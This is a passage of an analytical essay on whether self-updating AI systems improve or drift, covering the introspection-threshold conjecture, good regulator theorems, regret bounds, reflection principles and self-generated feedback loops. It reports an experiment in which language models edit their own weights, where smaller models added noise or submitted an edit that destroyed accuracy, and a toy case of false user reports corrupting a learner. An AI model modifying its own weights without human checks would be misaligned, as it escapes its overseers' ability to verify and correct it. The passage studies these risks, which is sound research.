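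Even with a complete description of itself, a system could not determine in general which changes are improvements. Zhang and colleagues also prove this, using Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to the property of performing at least as well as a given standard. Their own program avoids this problem by evaluating its successors only on what happens within its limited simulation, which in effect tests them on a finite sample.

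The introspection threshold is a conjecture. Stated carefully, it is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving version has the architecture described above. Zhang and colleagues add that this architecture does not guarantee rising performance. A conclusion about lasting improvement also requires the premise that a system which keeps improving without outside help must be capable of complete directed self-modification. They have not proved this premise, and there are reasons to doubt it.

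### Why the theorem does not reach online learning

Gradient updates are not complete in the sense of the theorem. The training program for the one-weight model can write to the weight but not to its own loss function, and the rule determines what value it writes. If the weight is 1 and the case is x = 2 with right answer 3, it can only write 1.2. Its changes are directed if the system includes the training program, but they are an outsider's edits if the system is the model alone. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, because it also requires completeness.

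Zhang and colleagues treat blind change as degenerative and associate it with systems below von Neumann's threshold. But von Neumann's own design suggests otherwise, since its improvements come from random changes to the blueprint followed by selection. The blueprint matters in that design because it lets a machine pass on its structure intact. A computer can copy a file of weights exactly without any description of what they do, so an online learner gets the same benefit without a blueprint. Zhang and colleagues object that copying a file relies on an operating system outside the file. This is true, and it means the learner isn't self-contained, but a company that wants its recommender to keep improving has no reason to remove that dependence.

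The disagreement also depends on what "lasting" means. If the right answer at x = 2 slowly rises from 3 to 4, the one-weight model can follow it for as long as feedback arrives, and so stay more accurate than a frozen copy. This is a lasting improvement, and it needs no self-representation. However, the model will never do more than multiply its input by a number. A system meant to get past such limits without an engineer has to be able to change its own design. The conjecture is much more plausible for that kind of system, but few people who update a deployed model are trying to build one.

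### Why self-improvement levels off

Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence for the threshold that present systems tend to stop improving. Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and some do worse after revising it. Systems that rewrite their own code still depend on benchmarks and criteria that people supply.

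These results fit the conjecture, but they also have simpler explanations. Self-Refine doesn't change the model's weights, so its plateau shows how much a frozen model can gain from rereading its work. Any learner restricted to a fixed class of functions will also level off as it nears the best function in that class. And a system with no source of right answers may have nothing to improve towards. If the one-weight model takes its own prediction of 2 as the right answer at x = 2, the error and gradient are both zero, so the weight stays at 1. A perfect self-representation would let the model predict this, but it would not contain the right answer, 3.

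Zhang and colleagues concede that model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the outputs of earlier models, is a separate explanation of saturation and would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. They also accept that an external reward can be used to select changes in place of a self-representation.

It is hard to say how far present language models fall short of the threshold. Zhang and colleagues read the literature as showing that models have only fragments of self-knowledge. Binder and co-authors found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, but Song and co-authors tested 21 models on judgements about grammar and found no such advantage. There is also no measure of how much self-modelling would be enough, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.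 Until researchers settle these questions, a defender of the conjecture can attribute almost any plateau in self-improvement to insufficient introspection.

### What a good regulator has to model

A much older theorem seems to support the demand for a self-representation. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title is often quoted as a principle, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) explains this as a requirement that the regulator contain a good approximation of what it regulates. If a self-improving system regulates itself, it would then have to contain a model of itself.

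The theorem is narrower than the slogan. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it as covering only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, meaning a simplified version that may merge some of the system's states but preserves its structure. Suppose a heating system keeps a room at 20 degrees by heating it when the weather is cold, cooling it when the weather is hot, and doing nothing when it is mild or cloudy. Its three responses are a simplified version of the four kinds of weather, with mild and cloudy merged. If it chose at random between two equally good ways of heating, it would regulate just as well, but the theorem would not cover it because it would no longer be the simplest regulator.

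*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics find the definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose and doubt that the proof establishes the main claim. For example, a system that kept the room at exactly 5 degrees in all weathers would count as perfectly good because its outcome never varies. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the complete state of the system and that everything is deterministic, and neither condition holds for an online learner.

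Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem for agents that see only part of their environment. Each internal state of the agent has a set of environment states that could accompany it, and the agent regulates well if every state in each set is acceptable. These sets can always serve as the agent's beliefs, because the agent's changes of state update them consistently as new observations arrive. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having a model, although the regulator need not consult one and the model need not match the true environment. Even a thermostat has a model in this sense, with its "on" state interpreted as the belief that the room is cold.

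In both versions, the regulator models the thing it regulates. For an online learner, that is mostly the source of its data. A recommender that keeps up with its users' tastes must in some way reflect those tastes, just as a weight of 1.5 in the small model reflects that right answers are 1.5 times the input. Neither version requires the recommender to model itself.

The argument is stronger when the learning process is what has to be controlled. For the one-weight model at x = 2, the loss curves upwards at a rate of 4 (the square of the input), and a step size of 1/4 takes the weight from 1 to exactly 1.5. A program that always picks the best step size has to respond to this curvature, so it needs some information about how the learner reacts to updates. But that information is a single number, much less than a complete self-description. The rule that halves the step size after an overshoot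 doesn't need even that number, though it has to make one failed attempt first.

### A model that edits its own weights by reasoning

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of what self-inspection can add, a November 2026 experiment in which a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights edited itself. The researchers asked the model to make itself better at mathematics. It had to write every new weight value through code, whereas SEAL uses gradient descent to change the weights.

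Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. Most of the failures were answers that reached the length limit before finishing, which scored zero. The model then took one action per turn. It could run code to read or replace its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It had 200 code runs but only 20 runs of the network. The weights the model used to reason stayed fixed throughout, and its edit affected only the runs it requested.

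To judge an edit, the model could request a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, let d be the share of answers that the edited version gets right minus the share that the unedited version gets right. Over m problems, the estimated effect is the average of d, and its standard error is

√(sum of (d − average)² / (m(m − 1))).

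With four problems and differences of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the average difference is 0.25 and the standard error is about 0.14. Pairing gives both versions the same problems, so neither benefits from easier ones. Single answers are still inconclusive, because two runs of identical weights with the same seed begin alike and then diverge.

In the main set of eight sessions, the researchers' software also tested the finished edit once on 256 problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model saw the result and chose whether to submit the edit. The researchers then evaluated each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers each. The original model scored 57.2% on this evaluation.

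| Session | Edit | Check on reserved problems (points) | Decision | Accuracy on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a timing parameter by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept after the model's own tests | None | Withdrawn | Not evaluated |
| 5 | Raise a decay rate in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not evaluated |
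| 6 | Lower a decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not evaluated |
| 8 | Raise the timing parameter by 0.5 in all 48 layers that have it | +2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 is not statistically significant. The check on the reserved problems was only a rough guide. It gave the same result for the edits of sessions 1 and 8, although their gains turned out to be 0.5 and 6.6 points (calculated from unrounded scores). The two evaluations also used different limits on answer length.

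Most of the improvement seems to come from more answers finishing within the test's length limit. In session 8, the share of answers cut off by the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Accuracy divided by the share of answers that finished is about 86% for the original model and for the edited models of sessions 2 and 8, so finished answers were right about as often as before. The gain is real under this limit, but a longer limit might shrink it.

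Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the same sessions had run in reverse order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't show improvements that build on one another, which is what the introspection threshold is about. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026, and the results come from one team and one family of models.

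Smaller models in the family failed. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and about 90% of its code runs ended in errors. The 4-billion-parameter version added random noise to its weights. In 17 paired tests the edited model solved nothing, yet it kept adding edits before withdrawing them all. The 9-billion-parameter version tested its changes only on problems it already failed, so it could not detect a loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. However, each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, while the largest had several, including some that produced nothing.

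### Inspection or testing

The model based its edits on both inspecting its own internals and testing changes, and the two contributions are hard to separate. In an earlier session with no check on reserved problems, it compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that didn't. The difference was largest in the late layers, so the model edited those first, and it learned only from testing that this mostly made things worse. It then weakened the same kind of difference by 5% in layer 8, where the change improved its test results. Accuracy on the 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

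Session 2 also relied on a direction measured in the hidden states. The best edit, from session 8, changed every parameter of one kind by 0.5. The model's explanation was that this would make the layers forget faster, so that long reasoning would get stuck less often. A model could give that explanation from general knowledge of how such layers work, without examining its own weights.

Inspecting the weights helped most in a second task, in which Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupted, compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and at most 162 in the others the model examined. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to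 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the values in only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%. The model found the fault by inspection, but its tests compared the repair with the broken copy and so did not show that the other 19 changes were lowering accuracy.

Here the model doing the repair was intact and worked on a damaged copy, so it is doubtful whether it was inspecting itself. The same doubt applies to the earlier MIT experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a different, much smaller model and stopped it from repeating itself endlessly. According to the Rio Times, Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Success seems to depend on an accurate diagnosis of the network and a fault that an edit can fix, whether or not the network makes the diagnosis itself.

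Fan and colleagues attribute the largest model's advantage to "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The smaller models could run the same tests, but they did not choose useful ones or act on the results. Some of the method came from the researchers, who told every model in the opening instructions to study its failures first, test changes at several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it. They also supplied a function for weakening a chosen direction.

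None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The software gave the model its own weights, a case in which they say a system needs no reflective structure. It also barred edits to several parts of the network, so the model could not fully modify itself. The model remained dependent on outside support, as they would say.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a simple search program given the same 20 runs of the network and the same paired test, which would best separate the effect of inspection from that of testing. Session 8's edit amounts to choosing one kind of parameter and one number to add to it. A program could work through a short list of such choices without any representation of the model, although random changes to 27 billion separate weights would have almost no chance of finding a useful edit in so few attempts. If the program did about as well, the gains would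 owe little to self-inspection. If it did much worse, that would show that inspection saves trials, which matters a great deal when each trial takes a lot of resources or when users have to live with the failures.

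## What makes a change an improvement rather than drift

Somebody has to decide what counts as a better result, whether a system finds its changes by inspecting itself or by trial and error. The step from 1 to 1.2 helped at x = 2 and hurt at x = 1, so arithmetic alone can't show whether it was an improvement.

### Improvement relative to four choices

Pu and colleagues start from Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning, in which a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, according to some measure, improves with that experience. A claim that a deployed model has improved must therefore state the measure and the tasks. It must also state a comparison, such as the frozen model, and a period, because a change that helps today can hurt next week.

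Changing any one of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether an update is an improvement. Suppose the model receives x = 1 (right answer 1) and x = 2 (right answer 3) once each per day. The first row of the table compares the model after the step to 1.2 with the frozen model, using average loss on both cases over one day. Each later row changes one choice.

| Choice changed | Comparison model | Updated model | Verdict |
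|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average loss 0.25 | Average loss 0.10 | Improvement |
| Measure: share of answers within 0.1 of the right one | 50% | 0% | Loss |
| Cases: only x = 1 | Loss 0 | Loss 0.02 | Loss |
| Comparison: a model that took a step of size 0.2, to w = 1.4 | Average loss 0.05 | Average loss 0.10 | Loss |
| Period: a week in which the right answer at x = 2 falls to 2 after the first day | Total loss 0.5 | Total loss 0.8 | Loss |

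Which row matters depends on what the model is for. If the predictions set the size of a machine part that has to fit within 0.1, the second row matters and the drop in average loss is irrelevant. The mix of cases also matters, because the step lowers average loss only if x = 2 makes up more than one case in 17. A developer who chooses the measure and the mix of cases after seeing the results can nearly always find an improvement to report.

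The measure also has to stay the same from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and co-authors in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally judged correctness fell. If a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed.

Drift, in the sense used so far, is change without evidence that it is an improvement, so even a helpful update counts as drift until somebody measures its effect. Engineers and researchers also use the word for more specific things, some of which are harmless.

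### Four things called drift

Sometimes "drift" means only that the weights have moved. In a model with weights a and b that predicts a times b times x, going from a = 1 and b = 1 to a = 2 and b = 0.5 moves the weights a distance of 1.12 but changes no output. Going instead to a = 1.1 and b = 1.1 moves them only 0.14 but raises every prediction by 21%. An update that moves the weights further therefore doesn't necessarily do more damage.

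Drift can also mean catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. For example, the model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (1, 0) correctly answers 1 for the old input (1, 0). If it then trains only on the new input (1, 1), whose right answer is 0, each step lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is then right, but the old one has fallen to 0.5. The harm starts small because the gradient of the loss on the old input is zero while the model still answers it correctly, and it grows as the steps add up.

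The forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1) get both cases right and training that alternated between the cases would reach them. Mixing stored old cases into the new data is therefore a natural remedy for this kind of forgetting. It would help less in the one-weight model, where no single weight gives 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, so adding old cases can only change how much error falls on each case.

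Whether forgetting makes a model worse depends on which of the old cases will come back. If a software update permanently renames a field in a server log, a model that forgets the old name does no worse on any log it processes afterward.

A third sense is a change in the goal that the system pursues, which can happen even if the loss function stays the same. Suppose the two-input model starts with the right rule, weights (1, 0), and so predicts x₁. In use, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the update rule includes weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The decay lowers w₁, the gradient steps compensate by raising both weights equally, and the weights end near (0.5, 0.5). The predictions hardly change on the cases that arrive, so a developer who watched only the loss in use would have no warning. But if a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 arrives, the model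 predicts about 2, and the right answer is 1.

Finally, the world can change while the model stays the same. In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish abrupt change, in which the data distribution stays fixed for a stretch and then jumps, from gradual change, in which it moves by at most a small amount γ from one case to the next. They measure this movement by the largest change in the probability of any event. If γ is 0.0001, the probability of an event can shift by up to 0.1 over 1,000 cases.

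Freezing a weight prevents one kind of drift but can allow another, because a frozen weight can't adjust when the right answer changes. When the right answers don't change, most updates improve the model little. Sima and colleagues study the case where the data never change and some function in the model's class gets every case right. They prove that retraining after cases 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on keeps the expected total loss within twice that of retraining after every case, provided that more data never make the retrained model worse on average. This schedule takes 14 updates for 10,000 cases. On images of handwritten digits, an even sparser schedule kept the total loss within three to four times that of constant retraining.

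They also prove that, without some prior information about the environment, no schedule can come close to the best one in every environment. How often a model should learn depends on how its environment changes, so frequent updates alone are not evidence of improvement.

### What a regret bound guarantees

For some learners, mathematics can limit the harm before any data arrive. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some fixed weights on the same cases. Let w_t be the weights before case t, g_t the gradient on that case and s the step size, and let u be any fixed weights at distance D from the starting weights. After each step, the squared distance to u is

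|w_{t+1} − u|² = |w_t − u|² − 2s × g_t · (w_t − u) + s² × |g_t|².

If the loss is convex in the weights, its curve never dips below its tangent, so the learner's extra loss on case t, compared with u, is at most g_t · (w_t − u). Adding up over T cases cancels every distance except the first and the last, and the last cannot be negative. If no gradient is longer than G, then

learner's total loss − total loss of u ≤ D²/(2s) + sG²T/2.

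Whenever the learner does worse than u, its step moves it towards u, and it has only the distance D to cover. The second term is the added loss from steps that overshoot.

When the comparison is the frozen model, D is zero. With s = 0.01, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the learner's total loss can exceed the frozen model's by at most 0.01 × 10,000/2 = 50, or 0.005 per case. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. Whether 0.005 is small depends on the frozen model's average loss. If that is 0.5 per case, the learner's loss can be at most 1% higher, but if it is 0.001, the learner's loss could be six times as large.

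The same bound can sometimes guarantee a gain. For fixed weights at distance 1 from the start, the bound is 50 + 50 = 100. Suppose the frozen model loses 500 in total and those other weights would have lost 200. The learner then loses at most 200 + 100 = 300, so it beats the frozen model by at least 200. But calculating these totals requires the right answer to every case, and anyone who has those answers can compare the learner with the frozen model directly. The bound is more useful in advance, as a limit on what can go wrong.

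In theory, the step size can also shrink as T grows. With s = D/(G√T), the bound becomes DG√T, and the permitted excess per case tends to zero. But as its steps get smaller, the learner becomes more like a frozen model and responds more slowly if the world changes.

The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. A single hidden unit shows what can happen. Suppose a model outputs u times x if that is positive and 0 otherwise, starting with u = 0.5 and step size s = 0.01. Every case has x = 1 and the right answer 0.5, so the frozen model is always right. Then 41 users in a row falsely report that the answer is −1, and the updates push u just below zero. From then on the model's output and gradient are both 0, so correct reports no longer change it. Over 10,000 cases, its total loss is about 1,230 higher than the frozen model's. With a convex loss, the guarantee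 would have limited that difference to 112.5, since no gradient exceeds 1.5. Without the cut-off at zero, the loss would be convex and the model would have recovered.

The example shows that the guarantee does not carry over. It doesn't show that such collapses are common, because a network with many units may have other units that can compensate.

When the learner influences its own data, the bound still holds for a convex loss, but it compares the learner with fixed weights only on the cases the learner received. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, an agent that always defects has no regret, because cooperating in those same rounds, each of which follows a defection, would have earned it less. But it would have earned more by cooperating from the start. Similarly, a frozen recommender would have shown different videos and collected different clicks.

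The regret bound also covers only the loss used to compute the steps. If that loss is a proxy, low regret means the learner did well on the proxy. And if the input x = 1 never arrives, the learner can lose its ability on that input without adding to its regret.

### What the average gradient shows

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study a guarantee that doesn't need convexity. A learner reaches gradient equilibrium if the average of its gradients tends to zero as cases accumulate. With a constant step size s, each step is −s times a gradient, so the steps add up to the total displacement of the weights. Dividing by sT gives

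average gradient = (first weights − last weights) / (sT).

If the weights stay within a fixed distance of where they began, the average gradient shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. For example, with a step size of s = 0.01 and T = 10,000 cases, weights that end within a distance of 1 of their starting point have an average gradient of length at most 0.01. The average gradient also shrinks to zero if the weights keep moving away from their starting point, as long as their distance from it grows more slowly than the number of cases.

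Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the weights behave this way if no gradient exceeds a fixed length and the gradient steps never point outwards beyond some distance from the origin. A single weight then stays within bounds. Two or more weights can spiral outwards because the steps can point sideways, but their distance from the origin grows only with the square root of T, and the average gradient still vanishes.

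The practical meaning of gradient equilibrium depends on the loss. For a squared error on a single adjustable number, the gradient is the prediction minus the right answer, so gradient equilibrium means the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. Suppose a frozen model's temperature forecasts are always 2 degrees too low. An online learner adds a correction, which starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of each day's remaining error. After 1,000 days the correction is 2, and the average error over the whole period is 2/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.02 degrees. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply this method to predictions of how long patients will stay in a Boston hospital, to remove the average bias for each ethnic group and each marital status.

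Gradient equilibrium does not guarantee a low loss. In one experiment, a learner predicted random numbers that average 0, starting from a prediction of 0 and using a step size of 0.2. No fixed prediction does better than 0 in the long run, so a model frozen at the start was already right. The learner's average error went to zero, but its regret per case did not, because each new number pulled its prediction away from 0. A short calculation gives its long-run loss as about 0.556 per case, compared with 0.5 for the frozen model.

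Low regret does not guarantee gradient equilibrium either. Suppose the right answers alternate between 2 and 3. The best fixed prediction, 2.5, is always off by 0.5. Predictions that alternate between 2.5 and 3.5 are also off by 0.5 every time, so they have zero regret, but every one is too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such a sequence of predictions exists for any data that vary.

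A network's average gradient can be near zero while its errors are large. The false reports switched off a hidden unit whose weight moved by a total of about 0.507, so its average gradient over 10,000 cases was about 0.005, although nearly all the model's answers were wrong by 0.5. In that model, a zero gradient no longer implies zero error. A learner can also be useful without reaching equilibrium. If the right answer rises by 0.01 with every case, a learner with a step size of 0.1 stays 0.1 behind, and its average gradient never reaches zero. By comparison, a frozen model that began with the right answer is off by 10 after 1,000 cases.

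### Learning as opposed to other changes of belief

Regret and gradient equilibrium describe a learner's results over a sequence of cases. Philosophers have instead tried to characterise learning by how beliefs change. A person's beliefs can change because she has seen new evidence, but also because she has forgotten something, taken a drug or believed a lie. A test that could separate changes caused by new evidence from the others might also separate learning from drift.

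I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and that it raises this value if there is any chance that the evidence will affect the choice. Suppose somebody has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 in some statement, and can take a bet that gains 1 if the statement is true and loses 1 if it is false. Betting now has an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose she can first look at evidence that will move her credence to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. At 0.9 she bets, with an expected gain of 0.8, and at 0.3 she declines, so looking first has an expected gain of 0.4. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

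Good's theorem assumes that the agent learns a definite proposition and conditionalises on it, which means adopting the credences she already had on the supposition that it was true. Gradient updates rarely fit this description, since nobody can state the proposition that a change to a billion weights expresses. Brian Skyrms introduced the term "black-box learning" for belief change through a hidden process. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) explains that the agent in such cases may be unable to put what she learns into words, or may just be about to think something over.

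In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that Good's result still holds in such cases on one condition, that the agent trusts her later self. This means that if she supposes her later credence in a statement will be r, her present credence in it, on that supposition, must also be r. Her present credence therefore equals the average of the later credences she expects. Philosophers call conditions of this kind reflection principles.

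The easier condition to check is that the average of the agent's possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current credence. A credence of 0.6 that is equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.3 passes, because the average is 0.6. If it is equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.5, it fails, because the average is 0.7. The agent then expects to become more confident but has no reason to be more confident now, which suggests that something other than evidence will influence the change.

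An agent who fails in this way can lose money for certain by trading at prices she considers fair. Suppose a bookmaker pays her 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the statement is true. Tomorrow he sells it back at her new price, gaining 0.30 if this is 0.90 and losing 0.10 if it is 0.50. He also bets her 0.20, at even odds, that her credence will fall to 0.50. He then gains 0.10 either way, without knowing anything she doesn't. If her later credence would instead be 0.90 or 0.30, he would gain or lose 0.30 on the resale, and a side bet at even odds could offset this but couldn't guarantee him a profit.

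An update can pass the average test without being an improvement. Suppose the agent thinks that the statement will be true half the time when her credence rises to 0.9, and 70% of the time when it falls to 0.3. The average is still 0.6. But her expected gain is zero if she waits and bets only when her credence is 0.9, and 0.2 if she bets now. Skyrms's stronger condition rules this out. His example of a foreseeable failure is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but knows that they will be just as dangerous. Ulysses tries to keep the song out, and makes sure that he can't act on it if he hears it. Similarly, a developer who expects false reports from users can filter the data or limit what the updated model can do.

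Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) treats reflection as a principle about favourable changes, such as learning, and adds a similar, backward-looking principle for unfavourable ones, such as forgetting. For a deployed model, looking backward could mean consulting a saved copy of the earlier weights.

### Whose expectations count

A plain gradient learner makes no forecast of its later self, so it seems that it can neither pass nor fail.

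Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, provides a version of the test that needs no such expectations. He proves that a shift from present credences to one of several possible later sets can be represented as conditionalising on some proposition, perhaps one that the agent cannot express, if and only if the present credences are a weighted average of the later ones, with the same weights for every statement. This test is weaker because it does not fix the weights in advance. A credence of 0.6 that could become 0.9 or 0.5 now passes, with weights of ¼ and ¾, although it would fail if both outcomes were assumed to be equally likely. A credence of 0.6 that could become only 0.9 or 0.7 fails with any weights, because both later values are higher than 0.6.

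Some gradient learners fit the pattern of reflection even though nothing in them represents their later forecasts. For example, a learner might have a single weight, its forecast probability of rain on the next day, with half the squared error as its loss and a step size of 0.1. If the forecast is 0.6, a wet day moves it to 0.64 and a dry day moves it to 0.54. If we use the learner's own forecast as the chance of rain, the average new forecast is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, the same as the current forecast.

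Every step size passes the test. With a step size of 1, the forecast jumps to 1 after a wet day and to 0 after a dry one, and the average is again 0.6, even though one day's rain doesn't justify certainty about rain the next day. Huttegger treats his condition as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient. In his example, there are two possible later states of belief, and each assigns a 90% probability to the other being the actual one. A shift to either state can pass the test, although each is badly wrong about which state is actual.

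The designer's expectations can help settle whether an update counts as learning. Suppose her knowledge of the local climate is worth nine days of observations, of which 5.4 were wet, so her credence in rain is 0.6. One more wet day raises it to 6.4/10, or 0.64, and a dry day lowers it to 5.4/10, or 0.54. The learner's forecast moves in exactly the same way with a step size of 0.1, so she can regard its next update as learning. If her knowledge were worth 99 days, she would move her credence by only a hundredth of the error, and a step size of 0.1 would look to her like an overreaction to one day's weather. In a stable climate her steps would also shrink over time, so a constant step size suits her only if she expects the climate to change.

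This has some precedent in a model by Skyrms, which Huttegger recounts, where an engineer sees a probabilistic automaton's probabilities shift without any proposition to explain the shifts. Skyrms suggests that the automaton may be conditionalising at the level of its machine language, which the engineer cannot access. By Huttegger's theorem, this is possible only if the shifts satisfy the weighted-average condition. The engineer can therefore reject some update processes without knowing how they work internally.

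But the designer has to apply the test to her own credences, not to the model's answers. Suppose she knows that the right answer at x = 2 is 3. She can then predict that the one-weight model's answers will go from 2 to 2.4 to 2.64. Each step is an improvement, even though the model's present answer is not the average of its expected later answers. This failure shows only that the answer of 2 was never her own best estimate. If the updated model forecasts a 90% chance of rain, she trusts it if her own credence in rain, given that forecast, is 0.9. Records can help her judge this, since she can count how often it rained after such forecasts.

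Even a good record of this kind doesn't show that the update was an improvement. If it rains on 60% of days, a model that always forecasts a 60% chance of rain has a perfect record but is little help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. An engineer updating a large language model may also have no definite expectations about its later outputs, and any she has may be wrong. Her expectations can justify treating an update process as learning, but separate evidence is needed to show that they are accurate.

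Good's theorem guarantees that more evidence cannot hurt, but only when it is added to the evidence the decision-maker already has. The guarantee covers an engineer who keeps the frozen model running, reads both forecasts and knows how far to trust each. An update that overwrites the old weights can discard information as well as add it, and the theorem gives no assurance about exchanging one body of evidence for another.

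The theorem also assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and lights it to check that it is dry. A recommender that learns what its users like by showing them videos may also violate the assumption, if the videos change what they like.

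## When the updated model shapes its own evidence

A deployed system produces much of the evidence used to judge its own updates. A recommender learns from clicks on videos it recommended, and a language model may learn from text it generated. In such a feedback loop, the loss can fall because the data have become easier to predict, even as the model gets worse at its task.

A toy model with a two-word vocabulary, A and B, shows how this happens. Its single weight p is the probability it gives to A, and after each word it moves p by a tenth of the error, like the rain forecaster. In real text 60% of the words are A, and p starts at the correct value, 0.6. Suppose the model then writes the text itself and learns from each word it writes. As with the forecaster, each step leaves p the same on average. But the average of p(1 − p), a measure of how uncertain the next word is, shrinks by 1% with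 every word, from 0.24 at the start to below 0.002 after 500 words. By then p is almost certainly close to 1 or 0, so the model repeats one word.

Meanwhile, the loss (half the squared error) on the model's own text has fallen from 0.12 to almost zero. On real text it has risen to about 0.2 if the model settled on A and 0.3 if it settled on B, an average of twice the starting loss. Every step passed the test that present forecasts should equal the average of later ones. A regret bound does not reveal the problem either, because it covers only the text the learner received. If a frozen copy with p at 0.6 writes the text instead, the learner's p fluctuates around 0.6 and its loss on real text stays near 0.126.

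### Language models that learn from their own text

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) found the same pattern in language models in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. Their main method updates some of a model's weights after every chunk of 1,024 tokens. Each stream was 128 chunks (128K tokens) long and began with eight chunks from a book. The model then wrote 105 chunks of its own, with pauses for testing. In one condition, the model kept the update from each chunk it wrote, and in the other it discarded the update. The generated text stayed in its context in both. At each pause, the researchers measured how well the model predicted later passages of the book, then restored its state from before the test so that the test could not affect the stream.

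The loss is in nats per token. A loss of L nats means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), so each additional nat divides that probability by about 2.7. The table shows the harm from keeping the updates, compared with discarding them, over six books with five runs each.

| Model | Added loss on real text (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token divided by |
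|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.01 | 20 |
| 760M | 6.00 | 400 |
| 3B | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The largest model was affected least, but the models also differ in how they were trained, so the table doesn't show that size was the reason. With the 125M model, the two conditions stayed close for the first 16K tokens, so an evaluation of that length would have found little wrong. An earlier test of the same method was that long.

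The same failure occurred when Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an openly available model. At a learning rate of 0.0001, keeping the updates on generated text made the model's predictions worse by 1.23 nats. At 0.00001, the estimated harm was 0.03 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. When the same model learned from real text, its predictions improved by 0.17 nats at the higher rate and 0.14 at the lower one. The higher rate was therefore usable, and the source of the text made it harmful.

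### Where the damage comes from

To test whether generated text did harm simply because it was poor training material, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write all the text while a second copy learned from it. The learner still updated after every chunk, but its updates could not affect what it read next. This removed 98.3% of the added harm at 125M and 98.8% at 760M, the two sizes tested. Most of the harm therefore depended on the model's updates affecting its later training text, as in the two-word model.

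How far the weights moved doesn't explain the damage either. In a separate comparison with the 125M model on eight books, the learners that moved furthest from their starting weights did less damage than the closed loop, and one of them improved.

| What the model learns from | Weight movement, relative to the starting weights | Final loss on real text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, updates discarded | 0.50% | 3.68 |
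| Its own text, updates kept | 0.86% | 6.51 |
| Text from a frozen copy | 1.39% | 3.75 |
| Real text | 1.76% | 3.32 |

Even the first model moved a little, because it kept its updates from the opening passage of real text.

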